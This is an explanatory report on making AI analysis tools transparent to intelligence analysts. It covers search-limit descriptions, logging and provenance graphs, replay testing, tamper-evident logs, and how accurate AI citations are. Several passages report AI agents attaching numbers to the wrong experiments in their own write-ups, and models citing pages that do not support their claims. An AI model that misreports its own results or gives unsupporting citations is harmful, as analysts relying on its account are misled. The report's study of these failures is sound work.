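In one session, reading the description of a search changed what an analyst inferred from its result. Analyst 4 asked about connections between Paul Richards and DGX Bodywork. Pan found no path, and the analyst assumed that none existed. Ten seconds later, after reading the description, the analyst said, "but it is only looking for three. Oh right." The search would have missed a path of four links. The analyst then planned to explore outward from Richards instead, and later in the session asked for any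 path between two organizations, not only the shortest.

Two others with access to the descriptions adjusted their wording. One asked to "go looser than association" and used the word "connection", knowing that Pan would then include indirect links. The other saw that a search had covered only direct links and asked for anyone who might link two people indirectly.

All five analysts without the descriptions misunderstood the search in some way. Analyst 3 worked out that "connections" meant indirect links but assumed Pan would return all of them. According to Hepenstal and colleagues, this led the analyst to form a misinformed hypothesis and discount a key potential suspect. Analyst 2 treated the connection on the screen as the only one and then dismissed Susan Leech as a "red herring".

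In interviews after the exercise, the researchers asked what an analyst might need to know about the whole system. Participants who had seen the descriptions mentioned its limitations, its rules and what it had not picked up. The others asked mostly where the data came from. An analyst who has never seen a search limit may not think to ask about one, so it is risky to design a tool only from what its users request.

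### How much the result supports

With five people in each group, one unusual analyst can shift an average considerably. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value when the prediction is right. Two-tailed tests would give roughly 0.084 for system understanding, 0.010 for misunderstanding and 0.018 for delays.

The researchers ran five tests, and each one adds a chance of a false positive. A simple correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.01. Only the results for misunderstanding and delays remain significant after that correction. If the tests are also two-tailed, the p-value for misunderstanding is at the threshold and the one for delays is above it.

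Analysts with the descriptions finished sooner, so the same number of correct remarks would give them a higher rate and make them seem to understand the system better. Finishing sooner would also raise their rate of misunderstanding, yet that rate was lower, which makes it the more convincing result.

The result is also partly to be expected, since people who have just read that a search stops at three links are less likely to get that fact wrong. Whether they reach better conclusions matters more, and the evidence on that is thin. All ten analysts, including the one who wrongly discounted a suspect, produced a plausible hypothesis that the data supported. This is possible because a hypothesis can fit everything on the screen and still depend on a mistaken belief about what is missing. But the final hypotheses were a poor test of the difference between the groups, because the exercise had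 no correct answer and the researcher began asking for a hypothesis only after the analyst had found Richards's connections.

Because both groups understood the scenario about equally well, Hepenstal and colleagues infer that the descriptions made the difference. The two non-significant results are weak evidence of equal understanding, since such a small study could easily miss a real difference. The team acknowledges that it used a single scenario, a small dataset and a restricted set of functions, and that analysts had little time to learn how Pan responded. Having one researcher operate Pan kept its usability constant, but the researcher also encouraged analysts in one group to click on the lightbulb to open the descriptions, a prompt they wouldn't get in daily work.

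There is little independent confirmation of these findings. The 2021 paper on Pan reports the same ten-analyst exercise, so the two publications count as one experiment. The project's doctoral thesis, *Designing a Transparent Conversational System for Intelligence Analysis*, reports that a further study validated the findings and pointed to possible deployment with the National Crime Agency. That study is encouraging, but the team was testing its own tool.

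Studies of other police tools are consistent with this but did not test the effect. In the evaluation of *CommAID* (2021), a tool for analyzing communications, the head of big data at a federal agency that supports criminal investigations tried to use the keyword search to look for concepts. The developers concluded that some filters needed a more detailed, hands-on explanation. *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) reports that participants at a law enforcement agency wanted justification and trustworthiness from AI systems, but this finding does not show how either would affect their work.

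A larger experiment is feasible. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) addresses a different question but draws on 2,544 judgments from 32 intelligence analysts. Each analyst took part in every condition, a design that needs fewer people to detect a difference. A similar study of Pan could use several scenarios with known answers and let the analysts operate the tool themselves.

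### Whether more information adds to the mental load

Some researchers expect transparency to do harm because every extra line on a screen takes attention from the case. Chen and colleagues predicted that workload would rise as a display shows more information, unless the design compensates. A study that Pan and colleagues cite found that transparency can distract users and undermine the simple rules of thumb they form about a system.

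Experiments have mostly found smaller drawbacks than this would suggest. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several tests of the three-level model. In one, participants watched for threats while keeping track of a small supply robot. They understood its reasoning better when the display included projections as well as reasons, and their workload did not differ between displays. In another, students chose between plans that a software agent proposed for unmanned vehicles. They made the best decisions with all three levels of information and took no longer to make them. A replication with a slightly different display also found better decisions and no extra workload, but participants responded more slowly.

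The same review describes a case in which extra detail cancelled the benefit of giving a reason. Participants guided a convoy with help from a program that recommended route changes. When they knew little about the alternative route, adding a reason such as "Dense Fog ahead" made them less likely to accept bad advice. When the program also gave the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", they did about as badly as participants who received no reason. The reviewers suspect that people found the time hard to interpret. ICD 203 lists the age of information among the things analysts should weigh, so leaving it out would be a poor remedy. A clearer label, such as "fog reported one hour ago", might work better.

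*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated the effect of extra information from the effect of a recommendation, which earlier studies had usually combined. Participants chose the best unmanned vehicle for a mission, sometimes with a recommendation and sometimes without, and the information on the display was not always accurate. More information made them faster and lowered their perceived workload, although critics had feared the opposite. But it significantly improved the accuracy of their choices only when they also received recommendations. The recommendations also made them worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate information.

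Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Studies of transparency use very different displays, so the average may combine displays that help with displays that don't.

Most of these experiments involved supervising vehicles or robots, where a decision takes seconds or minutes. An analyst building a case has more time to read, and Pan shows its descriptions only on request, so the load may be lower. The concern is more serious when an analyst has to sort alerts quickly. In that case, a few words beside each result, such as "direct links only", may be enough.

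### When the tool chooses its own searches

Pan's limits are easy to describe because its programmers fixed them in advance. Tools that search with language models are less predictable. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) contrasts them with formal systematic reviews, in which researchers list their keywords and databases. A researcher using an AI tool writes a request but sees only part of the search strategy, and may not know whether the tool stopped after the first 100 results. The resulting review covers only papers that are accessible online.

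An agent can also find a relevant document and never open it. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) tracked whether relevant papers appeared in an agent's search results and whether the agent then tried to open them. Relevant papers were much more likely to appear with keyword search than with raw search, but agents still left many of them unopened, including some near the top of the list. The researchers had enriched the test collection with relevant papers, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Analysts could not have learned of these omissions from a description of the search engine.

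*SearchAuditor* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed searches by AI agents, classifies such cases as a "search coverage gap", meaning that the agent never searched for or inspected a key path to the evidence, perhaps because it searched too narrowly or skipped an official source. The agent makes those choices during the run, so a developer can tell analysts in advance only which registers the agent can reach and how many results it can receive. To find out which registers the agent searched for Firm B and which results it opened, the analyst needs a record of that run.

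## Recording what the system did

Most software already keeps some record of each run in a log, a list of events in the order they happened. In the two-firms case, the log might have one line each for the analyst's question, the register search, the ranking step and the call to the language model. An analyst could use these lines to find the resignation notice only if the developers had chosen to store the necessary details in them.

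### What a log contains

Developers are starting to agree on common rules for such logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from an open-source project for recording how software runs, sort the details of a call to a language model by how strongly the project wants developers to record them:

| Detail of the call | Level |
|---|---|
| Kind of operation and name of the provider | Required |
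| Name of the model requested; random seed, if the request includes one | Required when available |
| Name of the model that responded, temperature, amount of text in and out | Recommended |
| Text sent to the model, text it returned, standing instructions, descriptions of its tools | Opt-in |

The temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the seed is the starting number for that randomness. The requested and responding models can have different names, because a developer may ask for "gpt-4" and get an answer from a specific version such as "gpt-4-0613".

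If a tool doesn't record the opt-in details, its log helps an engineer track costs and delays but is of little use to an analyst. The log would show that a particular model received a few thousand words at 10:14, but not which five records those words came from. OpenTelemetry warns that the text is likely to contain personal or other sensitive information. It also advises against recording tool descriptions by default because they can be very long.

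These conventions are unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development", and had made no official release by August 21. The conventions now also cover an agent's planning steps and tool calls, but these appear in a log only if the developer's software records them. Field names can still change, so logs from two versions of the same tool may not match.

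Analysts need more than a log of model calls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, surveyed 71 works on tracing AI agents and listed the parts of a run that a trace can capture. For the two-firms tool, a useful trace would contain:

- the analyst's question and the developers' standing instructions to the model
- the search terms, the register searched, and all 12 results in order, including the seven discarded ones
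- each tool call with its arguments, which are the values the model filled in, and the result
- anything the tool read from or wrote to its memory, meaning notes that an agent keeps from one run to the next
- the exact text the model received and the answer it returned
- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and settings

The arguments that the model passes to a tool are easy to overlook. If the model fills in the wrong company number, the register will return an accurate record of the wrong firm. A log that contains only "register lookup: successful" would not show the mistake.

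### From a log to a graph

A log gives the order of events, but one event may follow another without depending on it. A provenance graph adds links that show how the parts of a run are related. Many such graphs build on PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has three kinds of node: entities, which are items such as documents; activities, which are steps such as a search; and agents, which are the people, organizations or programs responsible for those steps.

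One line of a log usually has to become several nodes. In the line "searched register for Firm A and Firm B, 12 results", the search is a step, while the search terms and the list of results are items. One link in the graph shows that the search used the terms, and another shows that it generated the list. Wang and colleagues offer a test for telling items from steps. An item has content that someone can compare with the content of another item, whereas a step has an actor, a start and an end.

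*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to AI agents by adding nodes for prompts, models, model calls, responses and tool runs. Its open-source software captures most of this automatically. A developer adds one line of code above each tool and wraps the language model in a small program that copies every prompt and response into a database, along with the model's name and settings.

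Researchers demonstrated this kind of record-keeping on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of possible control settings, another program scores them, and a language model chooses one. Each choice influences the next, so a single error can spread through the thousands of layers in a typical print. An engineer who finds a faulty layer can follow the links back through the decision, the language model's response and the prompt to the sensor data.

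The demonstration was preliminary, and the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The first version recorded only an ID and a name for the agent itself, although the design also allows for recording the versions of the agent's model and tools. Wang and colleagues' survey still based its description of the system on the 2025 paper.

PROV describes how items came about, but it never compares their content. It can express that the model received record 5 and produced claim 4, but not that record 5 fails to support claim 4. Wang and colleagues therefore use nine kinds of link, in four families. They also label each link by its origin:

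- **Recorded** links come from the software, which logged them as it ran. Wang and colleagues call these "instrumented".
- **Self-reported** links are the AI's own assertions, such as a citation. Their term is "declared".
- **Inferred** links come from a person, a model or a test that judged the run afterwards.

| Family | Link | When it holds | Possible origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | uses | The software supplied an item to a step | Recorded |
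| | generates | A step produced an item | Recorded |
| | updates | A new version replaced an old one in the same place, such as a memory entry | Recorded if the memory keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
| Causal | triggers | An item or step caused another step to happen at all | Recorded if the software starts the step automatically, otherwise inferred |
| | depends on | A step would have gone differently without a particular item or earlier step | Inferred |
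| Derivation | derives | One item's content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another's | Self-reported or inferred |
| Semantic | supports | An item gives enough reason to accept a claim or take a step | Self-reported or inferred |
| | contradicts | Two items cannot both be true | Self-reported or inferred |
| | invalidates | Newer information, at least as authoritative, makes a claim, memory or step unusable | Self-reported or inferred |

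How far an analyst can rely on a link depends on its origin. Anyone with the log can check a recorded link. A self-reported link is the weakest kind, since a model can cite a record that does not support the claim, or mention a record in its written reasoning that had no effect on the answer. An inferred link is a judgment, and two careful people may disagree about, for example, whether a three-year-old appointment notice is enough to support the claim that D "is" a director. Wang and colleagues want reviewers to set the threshold for support in advance and report how often they agree.

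Links between the same two nodes can have different origins. When the AI cites record 5 for claim 4, the graph gains a self-reported "supports" link. If an analyst checks the record and agrees, the graph also gains an inferred link. A single accuracy figure for the whole graph would mix checkable facts with judgments, so Wang and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for each.

### The two-firms case as a graph

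The main part of the graph for the two-firms answer has only nine links:

| From | Link | To | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register search | uses | Analyst's question | Recorded |
| Register search | generates | List of 12 results | Recorded |
| Ranking step | uses | List of 12 results | Recorded |
| Ranking step | generates | Shortlist of five records | Recorded |
| Model call | uses | Records 1 to 5 | Recorded |
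| Model call | generates | Answer with claims 1 to 4 | Recorded |
| Record 1 | supports | Claim 1: D is a director of Firm A | Self-reported; the analyst agrees |
| Record 5 | supports | Claim 4: the firms are under common control | Self-reported; the analyst disagrees |
| Resignation notice | contradicts | Claim 2: D is a director of Firm B | Inferred by the analyst |

The analyst can add the last link only if the software stored the full list of 12 results. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a step does not use a passage that the software filtered out beforehand, so a complete log of what the model used would contain records 1 to 5 but not the notice.

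Once the list is in the graph, software can help find such records. Wang and colleagues call an item "omitted" if it was available during the run but supports no claim in the answer. After reviewers have judged which records support which claims, a program could list the omitted ones, including the resignation notice. Most will be irrelevant. A list of seven is short enough to read anyway, but an agent that has run 40 searches could leave hundreds.

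The notice contradicts claim 2 but not record 2, because D could have joined the board three years ago and left last year. If D had instead resigned a week after the run, the new notice would invalidate the claim. The claim would stay in the graph, marked as unusable from that date, so anyone who had relied on it could see what they knew at the time.

A missing link in a trace means only that nobody has established a relation between two nodes, and a missing node may mean only that nobody logged the item. Wang and colleagues found no agreed way to measure how complete a trace is, because the missing parts can't be counted. They suggest running a tool in a test setup that records everything, then comparing the tool's own trace with that record.

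### Influence is not support

An item can change an answer without justifying it. In the two-firms case, the address filings may have led the model to conclude that D controls both companies, although a shared address does not establish control. The graph would then have a "depends on" link from the model call to the filings, but no "supports" link from the filings to claim 4. An analyst who found only the "depends on" link might mistake the filings for evidence of claim 4, when they only explain how the model made the error.

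A false memory can cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent noted during an earlier investigation that D owns Firm B, and this note prompts it to search for D's other companies. If an analyst later disproves the note, the graph should record that the note is false but still show that it prompted the search. Deleting the note would make the search appear to have no cause.

A source can also support a claim without having influenced it. For example, a list of directors may support claim 1 even if it is in a register that the tool never searched. An analyst can use that list to check whether claim 1 is true, but it does not help to establish how the tool reached the claim.

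### Finding influence by replay

An analyst can see from a log that the model received five records, but not which of them affected its answer. Wang and colleagues note that a step may use ten items and depend on only one. More detailed logging does not solve this, because it cannot record what the answer would have been if an item had been missing or different. To find out, someone has to remove or change an item, run the step again and compare the answers. Removing an item is called ablation, and running the step again is called a replay.

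Wang and colleagues recommend, unusually, that developers with a limited budget log each step but not every word the model processes. They suggest spending the savings on the ability to replay runs and on clear rules for judging support. Testing each possible dependence by replay takes at least one extra run. They also describe related methods, such as inserting an error to see what it affects.

Ablation can miss an influence when two items contain the same information. Record 2 shows D joining Firm B's board, and record 5 also names D as a director. If an analyst removes only one of these records, the model may still make claim 2 because of the other. Removing each record separately would therefore suggest that the claim depends on neither, and the analyst would have to remove both to see the dependence.

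Randomness causes a different error. Suppose the model concludes that the firms are under common control in 70% of runs, whether or not it receives the address filings. One run with the filings and one without will still disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so an analyst who compared a single pair could easily credit the filings with an effect they do not have. The remedy is to run both versions many times and compare how often the model reaches that conclusion. Setting the same seed helps, but OpenTelemetry describes it only as making the same result more likely.

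The data may also have changed. If the replay searches the live register again, a new filing could alter the answer and look like an effect of the ablation. A replay should therefore use the stored search results. That is harder with an agent, because removing one record may lead it to run searches that have no stored results.

### Knowing which version ran

A replay is most informative when the software is the same as in the original run, which is often difficult to confirm. In Azarang's August 2026 survey, none of the 47 platforms fingerprinted the full configuration by default. The survey also shows what can change even when a platform keeps part of the configuration fixed:

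| Platform | What it keeps fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Numbered revisions of an agent | Files at the storage addresses that a revision lists |
| Vercel | Each deployed version of an application | Which model answers, through separate routing rules |
| Ollama | A fingerprint of the model, its instructions and parameters | The configuration of the software that runs it |

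Anthropic was introducing numbered versions that cover an agent's model, instructions and tools, while OpenAI had scheduled its own versioning features to shut down on November 30, 2026. The shutdown leaves OpenAI's customers to keep these records themselves.

Azarang's survey covers what vendors' documentation describes, which may differ from what their software does. Language models graded the documentation in two passes under a fixed protocol, and the second pass had no access to the first pass's grades. For 23 of the 27 AI platforms, the passes agreed on whether the platform records a full fingerprint. The second pass found none that does so by default, so the main finding does not depend on how Azarang settled the disagreements.

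Even a careful customer may not know which model answered. Azarang cites *Silent Updates*, a study of nine companies that serve their own models and seven that host models for others. None published information that would let an outsider verify that the model in service was the documented one.

An agency can reduce this uncertainty by storing its own copies and fingerprints of the instructions, tool descriptions and settings it controls. It can also fingerprint a downloaded model that it runs on its own computers, but with a hosted model it has to rely on the provider. Even when the fingerprints match, the system may behave differently because something unrecorded has changed.

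### Protecting the record

Analysts can trust a log only as far as they trust the people who can edit it. Wang and colleagues distinguish logs that are only stored from logs that are also protected against later changes, and find no such protection in the published descriptions of the tracing systems they compared. The systems may have protections that their developers did not describe. If the descriptions are complete, however, whoever operates the agent could delete, shorten or reorder the log.

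That matters little when developers read their own logs to fix a fault, but much more when an inspector examines a vendor's log after a failed operation, because the vendor may have reasons to hide what happened.

Software commonly protects a log by chaining its entries. It computes a fingerprint of each entry together with the previous fingerprint, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprints that follow. If a separate organization holds the latest fingerprint, the operator cannot rebuild the chain without being detected. Wang and colleagues suggest that a commitment to the nodes, links and their order may be enough to detect deletions without revealing the contents. These methods protect only what the software wrote down, so a tamper-proof log can still lack the seven discarded records or contain a "supports" link that is wrong.

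The more complete a trace is, the harder it is to protect privacy and secrecy. A trace can hold personal data, classified documents, passwords and an analyst's line of inquiry in one place. Logging discarded results increases the risk, since some of the seven discarded records may name people who matched the search by accident. Wang and colleagues call for limits on what software stores, who can read it and how long it is kept, but they acknowledge that such limits can remove material an inspector would want to check.

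A partial solution is to store a record's identifier and fingerprint instead of its text. The analyst could then open the resignation notice in the register and confirm that it had not changed since the run. But if the register has replaced or deleted the notice, the fingerprint will show only that something is different, not what the tool originally found.

Another organization may also hold part of the record. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, observe that people usually cannot see what happens to data once it moves from one software component or organization to another. In the two-firms case, the agency may log its request to a search vendor and the 12 results it received, while only the vendor knows which records its own filters removed. Agencies could require that information by contract, and Singh and colleagues suggest using contracts this way to track how other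 organizations handle shared data.

### Recording what the analyst did

According to Singh and colleagues, a provenance record can cover the actions of staff. An analyst might narrow the search, delete a claim or change "are under common control" to "may be under common control". If the log ends with the tool's answer, a reader of the finished report cannot tell which words came from the model and which from the analyst.

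In *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work*, Rogers and Crisan (2023) studied software that automates parts of data analysis, such as choosing a statistical model, and found it hard to trace "what was done, by whom (or what), and when". They designed AutoML Trace, an interactive sketch that shows the items people and software created, how the items depend on each other and how they changed over time. By their standard, people can trace an item if they know exactly what it is, when and how it came about, and what has changed in it since then.

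The same approach would let a supervisor see that the analyst opened record 2, read the appointment notice and kept claim 2, but not whether the analyst noticed the date. A logged click on "I understand that this search covers only one register" proves only that the software displayed the warning and somebody clicked. The person may not have understood the warning, or even read it. In the Pan experiment, the researchers judged understanding from what analysts said aloud, most of which a log of clicks would have missed.

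A short written reason would be more informative than a click. The tool could ask the analyst to explain why a three-year-old notice is enough to support a claim about the present. An analyst who has to answer may go back and look for a resignation. But the answer is still self-reported, and an analyst with 200 alerts to clear may paste the same sentence into every box.

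## Linking each claim to its source

An analyst who has no time to read a run's log can still follow the citations, which are the numbers or links that connect a statement to a document. In the two-firms case, five citations connect four claims to records in the company register. How much an analyst can rely on a citation depends partly on how the tool produced it.

### Who writes the citation

In many tools, the language model writes the citations itself. The software numbers the five records, puts them in the model's input and instructs the model to add a record's number after each statement that relies on that record. *C²-Cite* (2026) explains that this method needs only one pass but depends on the model following the format precisely. The model generates the number as it does any other text, so the citation is a self-reported link.

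Other tools add citations after a model has written its answer. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes software that searches for documents using both the question and the answer, uses a model to check whether the documents agree with the answer, and edits statements they do not support. The model that wrote the answer may never have received the cited documents.

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) used four datasets to compare citing sources while generating an answer with adding citations afterward. They found a consistent trade-off between how much of an answer the citations covered and how often the citations were correct. Search quality mattered most in both approaches.

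Developers can also have other software do part of the linking instead of the model. In *SpheriCity*, Qayyum, Werner and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that answers questions from 36 reports on how cities manage materials and waste. Their software stores the file name and page number with every passage it extracts, and the citations draw on these, which makes an invented page number much less likely. But the instructions for one version still tell the model to cite a file and page, so the model seems to decide which passage goes with which statement. Qayyum and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still misrepresent or overgeneralize a passage.

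### Checking quotations

If a tool has to quote its source, software can catch invented quotations by searching the source for the same words. In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested such a check on AI assessments of job interviews. A language model wrote the candidates' answers, and an AI evaluator judged each answer against three criteria. The system then recommended advancing or rejecting the candidate, or deferring the decision.

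The final test had 216 answers and therefore 648 assessments. The check found the quoted words in 608 of them, and another 34 did not need a quotation. It flagged the remaining six. Alsayed then counted how often the system's decisions, leaving out deferrals, disagreed with a set of reference decisions:

| Stage | Without the quotation check | With the quotation check |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier validation | 26 of 198 (13.1%) | 26 of 192 (13.5%) |
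| Final test | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 8 of 195 (4.1%) |

One fewer disagreement is a very small gain, and the quotation check may not have caused it, because the version with the check also used different decision rules. The reference decisions are weak evidence of the correct decision, since they came mostly from the same family of models that wrote the answers.

Nearly all the quotations were genuine, so the check had few to reject. Alsayed points out that a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant, ambiguous or too weak to justify the assessment. In the two-firms case, the tool could quote, word for word, the line in record 2 that appoints D to Firm B's board. The quotation would pass the check even though D has since resigned.

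### Tying each number to a calculation

A text search is even less useful for numbers, because the same figure can appear in many places with different meanings. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes MAKA, a system that recommends corrections for machining titanium rotor blades and records where each number came from. Its language models choose which calculations to run, but ordinary programs do the arithmetic.

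The agent that runs these programs must return a "provenance map", which ties every number it reports to the identifier of the program output that contains it. A second agent, the critic, checks that every number in the recommendation appears in the map and that the proposed correction is physically plausible and within safety limits. It can accept the recommendation, send it back for revision or refer it to a person. If the recommendation still fails after a set number of attempts, the critic must refer it to a person.

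For one pair of inspection points, MAKA recommended changing the tool's radius setting by 0.001164 and its length setting by 0.002497. Both figures come from a single correction, split according to the cutting tool's fixed tilt of 25 degrees. Dividing the first by the second should therefore give the tangent of 25 degrees, about 0.466, and it does. An engineer can make this check only if they know which calculation produced the numbers.

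The map does not show whether MAKA ran the right calculation. Hoang and colleagues tested this separately by withholding some of the hints about which programs a question required. They scored the choice of programs from 0 to 1, penalizing missing and unnecessary ones. Adding the critic raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.67, but many choices were still wrong. The tests did not measure whether the map helps engineers find errors.

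AI agents often attach numbers to the wrong result when they write up research. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers in which AI agents reported their own experiments. They checked 211 reported results by hand against the agents' files and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared somewhere in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only six were missing. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are misplaced in this way. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but the only matching entry in the files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

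A program that only looks for the value somewhere in the files accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words attached to each matching entry in the files:

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words around the claim)

Suppose nine relevant words surround the claim and six are attached to the entry, with three in common. That makes 12 distinct words, so the score is 3/√(12 × 9), or about 0.29. The checker requires at least 0.12. It also repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the claim only if the claim's own number scores higher than all of them. This helps prevent false matches in files with so many similar figures that almost any number would match.

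Human reviewers agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified were supported. But the checker certified only about a third of the properly supported numbers, and in a separate sample, 19 of the 31 numbers it did not certify were supported. An analyst should therefore treat a missing certification as a reason to check the number, not as evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the supported numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker.

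### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually grade citations with two measures, which *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) credits to a 2023 benchmark by Gao and colleagues. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their cited sources. It normally covers only claims that need a source, and any of these without a citation count as unsupported. Citation precision is the share of citations that help support the claim they accompany.

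| Claim | Cited records | Do the records together support the claim? | Citations that contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. D is a director of Firm A | 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. D is a director of Firm B | 2 | Yes, if the judge accepts an old notice | 1 of 1 |
| 3. The firms share an address | 3 and 4 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 4. The firms are under common control | 5 | No | 0 of 1 |
| **Total** | | **Recall: 3 of 4, or 75%** | **Precision: 4 of 5, or 80%** |

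The weak evidence for common control lowers both scores, but neither score shows that D has resigned. Each claim is checked only against the records cited for it, and record 2 does show D joining the board. A stricter judge might decide that a three-year-old notice can't support a claim about the present, which would lower recall to 50% and precision to 60%. The analyst would then know that claim 2 needs better evidence, but not that it is false.

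The scores also depend on how the judge defines support. When measuring precision, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, accepts a source if it supports some key points of the statement. Record 5 names D as a director of Firm B, so a lenient judge might accept it for claim 4 and raise precision to 100%.

A better test would check separately whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, has its judge answer the first question using only the cited source and the second using all the available evidence. The judge could then mark Claim 2 as supported by its source but contradicted by the evidence, if that evidence included the resignation notice.

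### How accurate citations are in current tools

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research reports that 14 models wrote using web search. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic. But the pages supported the specific facts in only 39 to 77% of cases, depending on the model. A reader who only glances at a cited page may therefore be reassured even when it does not support the claim.

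More searching made this worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls that two models could make:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The models may confuse facts from different pages as the amount of material grows. A longer search may therefore give analysts a record that a short one would miss, but it may also produce more citations that do not support the claims they are attached to.

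The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model judged whether each page supported the facts. The researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments and adjusted its instructions. It also judged each citation separately, which is unfair to claims that need two sources. In the two-firms case, record 3 gives only Firm A's address and record 4 only Firm B's, so a strict judge could reject both and approve just two of the five citations. The models tested are from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

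*OpenBioRQ* (2026) found a similar pattern when three models with downloadable weights answered biomedical research questions. Of 4,649 citations to real publications, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. With a different model as judge, 11% pointed to the wrong paper.

Many research tools pass material through several agents before writing the report, and a citation can go wrong at any stage. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced these errors by comparing each agent's output with the input that agent had received. They distinguish four types of error, illustrated here with invented examples:

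| Error | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Wrote something its input does not support | It concludes that the firms are under common control |
| Reliance on uncited input | Used a statement that already lacked a source | It repeats an address from another agent's unsourced notes |
| Uncited output | Dropped all the citations | It copies D's directorship but omits record 1 |
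| Insufficient citations | Kept only some of the citations it needed | It cites record 3 for the shared address but omits record 4 |

In AI-Q, an open-source tool from Nvidia, 85% of the errors in final reports began with the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Agents that summarized one document at a time made errors in 1 to 15% of the sentences tested, compared with 62% for an AI-Q agent that summarized several documents together.

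These figures also depend on a language model's judgment, which matched human labels for 76% of the 50 sentences that people checked. Even so, they suggest that the final agent cites better when it is told to avoid uncited information and given original passages instead of another agent's notes. Hirsch and colleagues made both changes, which raised citation recall by about five percentage points.

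### Whether people open the sources

Citations help only if somebody checks them, and members of the public seldom do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 people in the US, who clicked on a source in only about 1% of their visits to Google's AI-written summaries. Many of those searches were probably too trivial to need checking. But *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) also found low rates in a user study of chatbots. ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction remained high even with a chatbot whose references were less accurate.

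Displaying sources can increase trust without increasing scrutiny. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people were more confident in AI answers that came with sources. Those who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, but some still accepted wrong answers.

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested whether a better layout would help. The study randomly assigned 372 people in the US to one of four versions of a chatbot and asked them to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Everyone had to ask the chatbot at least four questions and cite at least four sources. The chatbot showed each person about 26 citations on average.

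| Layout | Where the source details appear | Times a person pointed at a source card | Times a person opened a source to read | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | In a closed list above the answer | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a card that appears over the citation | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | Below the answer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | Beside the text that cites the source | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

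People opened a source less than once per question in every layout. They pointed at sources far more often in the sidebar and footer, but sometimes the pointer may just have been crossing the cards on its way elsewhere. The layout had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or how transparent they thought it was.

The choice between a sidebar and a collapsible list did seem to affect the essays, which a language model graded for critical thinking. The sidebar was associated with lower scores than the list when the chatbot gave few citations and higher scores when it gave many. The crossover was at about 18 citations per session, based on He and Liu's rounded estimates. They tested many outcomes, so chance could explain some of the significant results.

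None of these studies tested intelligence or police analysts, who have to justify their sources and probably open more of them. Displaying the relevant passage and its date beside the claim can make checking sources easier, since an analyst then sees the age of record 2 without opening it. But even an analyst who reads every cited record will not find the resignation notice. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites evidence that the pages a search tool visits differ from the pages it cites, and warns against treating citations as a complete record of the search.

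## Showing which inputs drove a prediction

A classifier or ranking model returns only a number, such as the match score that put the resignation notice ninth in the two-firms case, so there are no sentences to support with citations. To find out why the notice scored so low, an analyst has to know which of its features raised or lowered its score.

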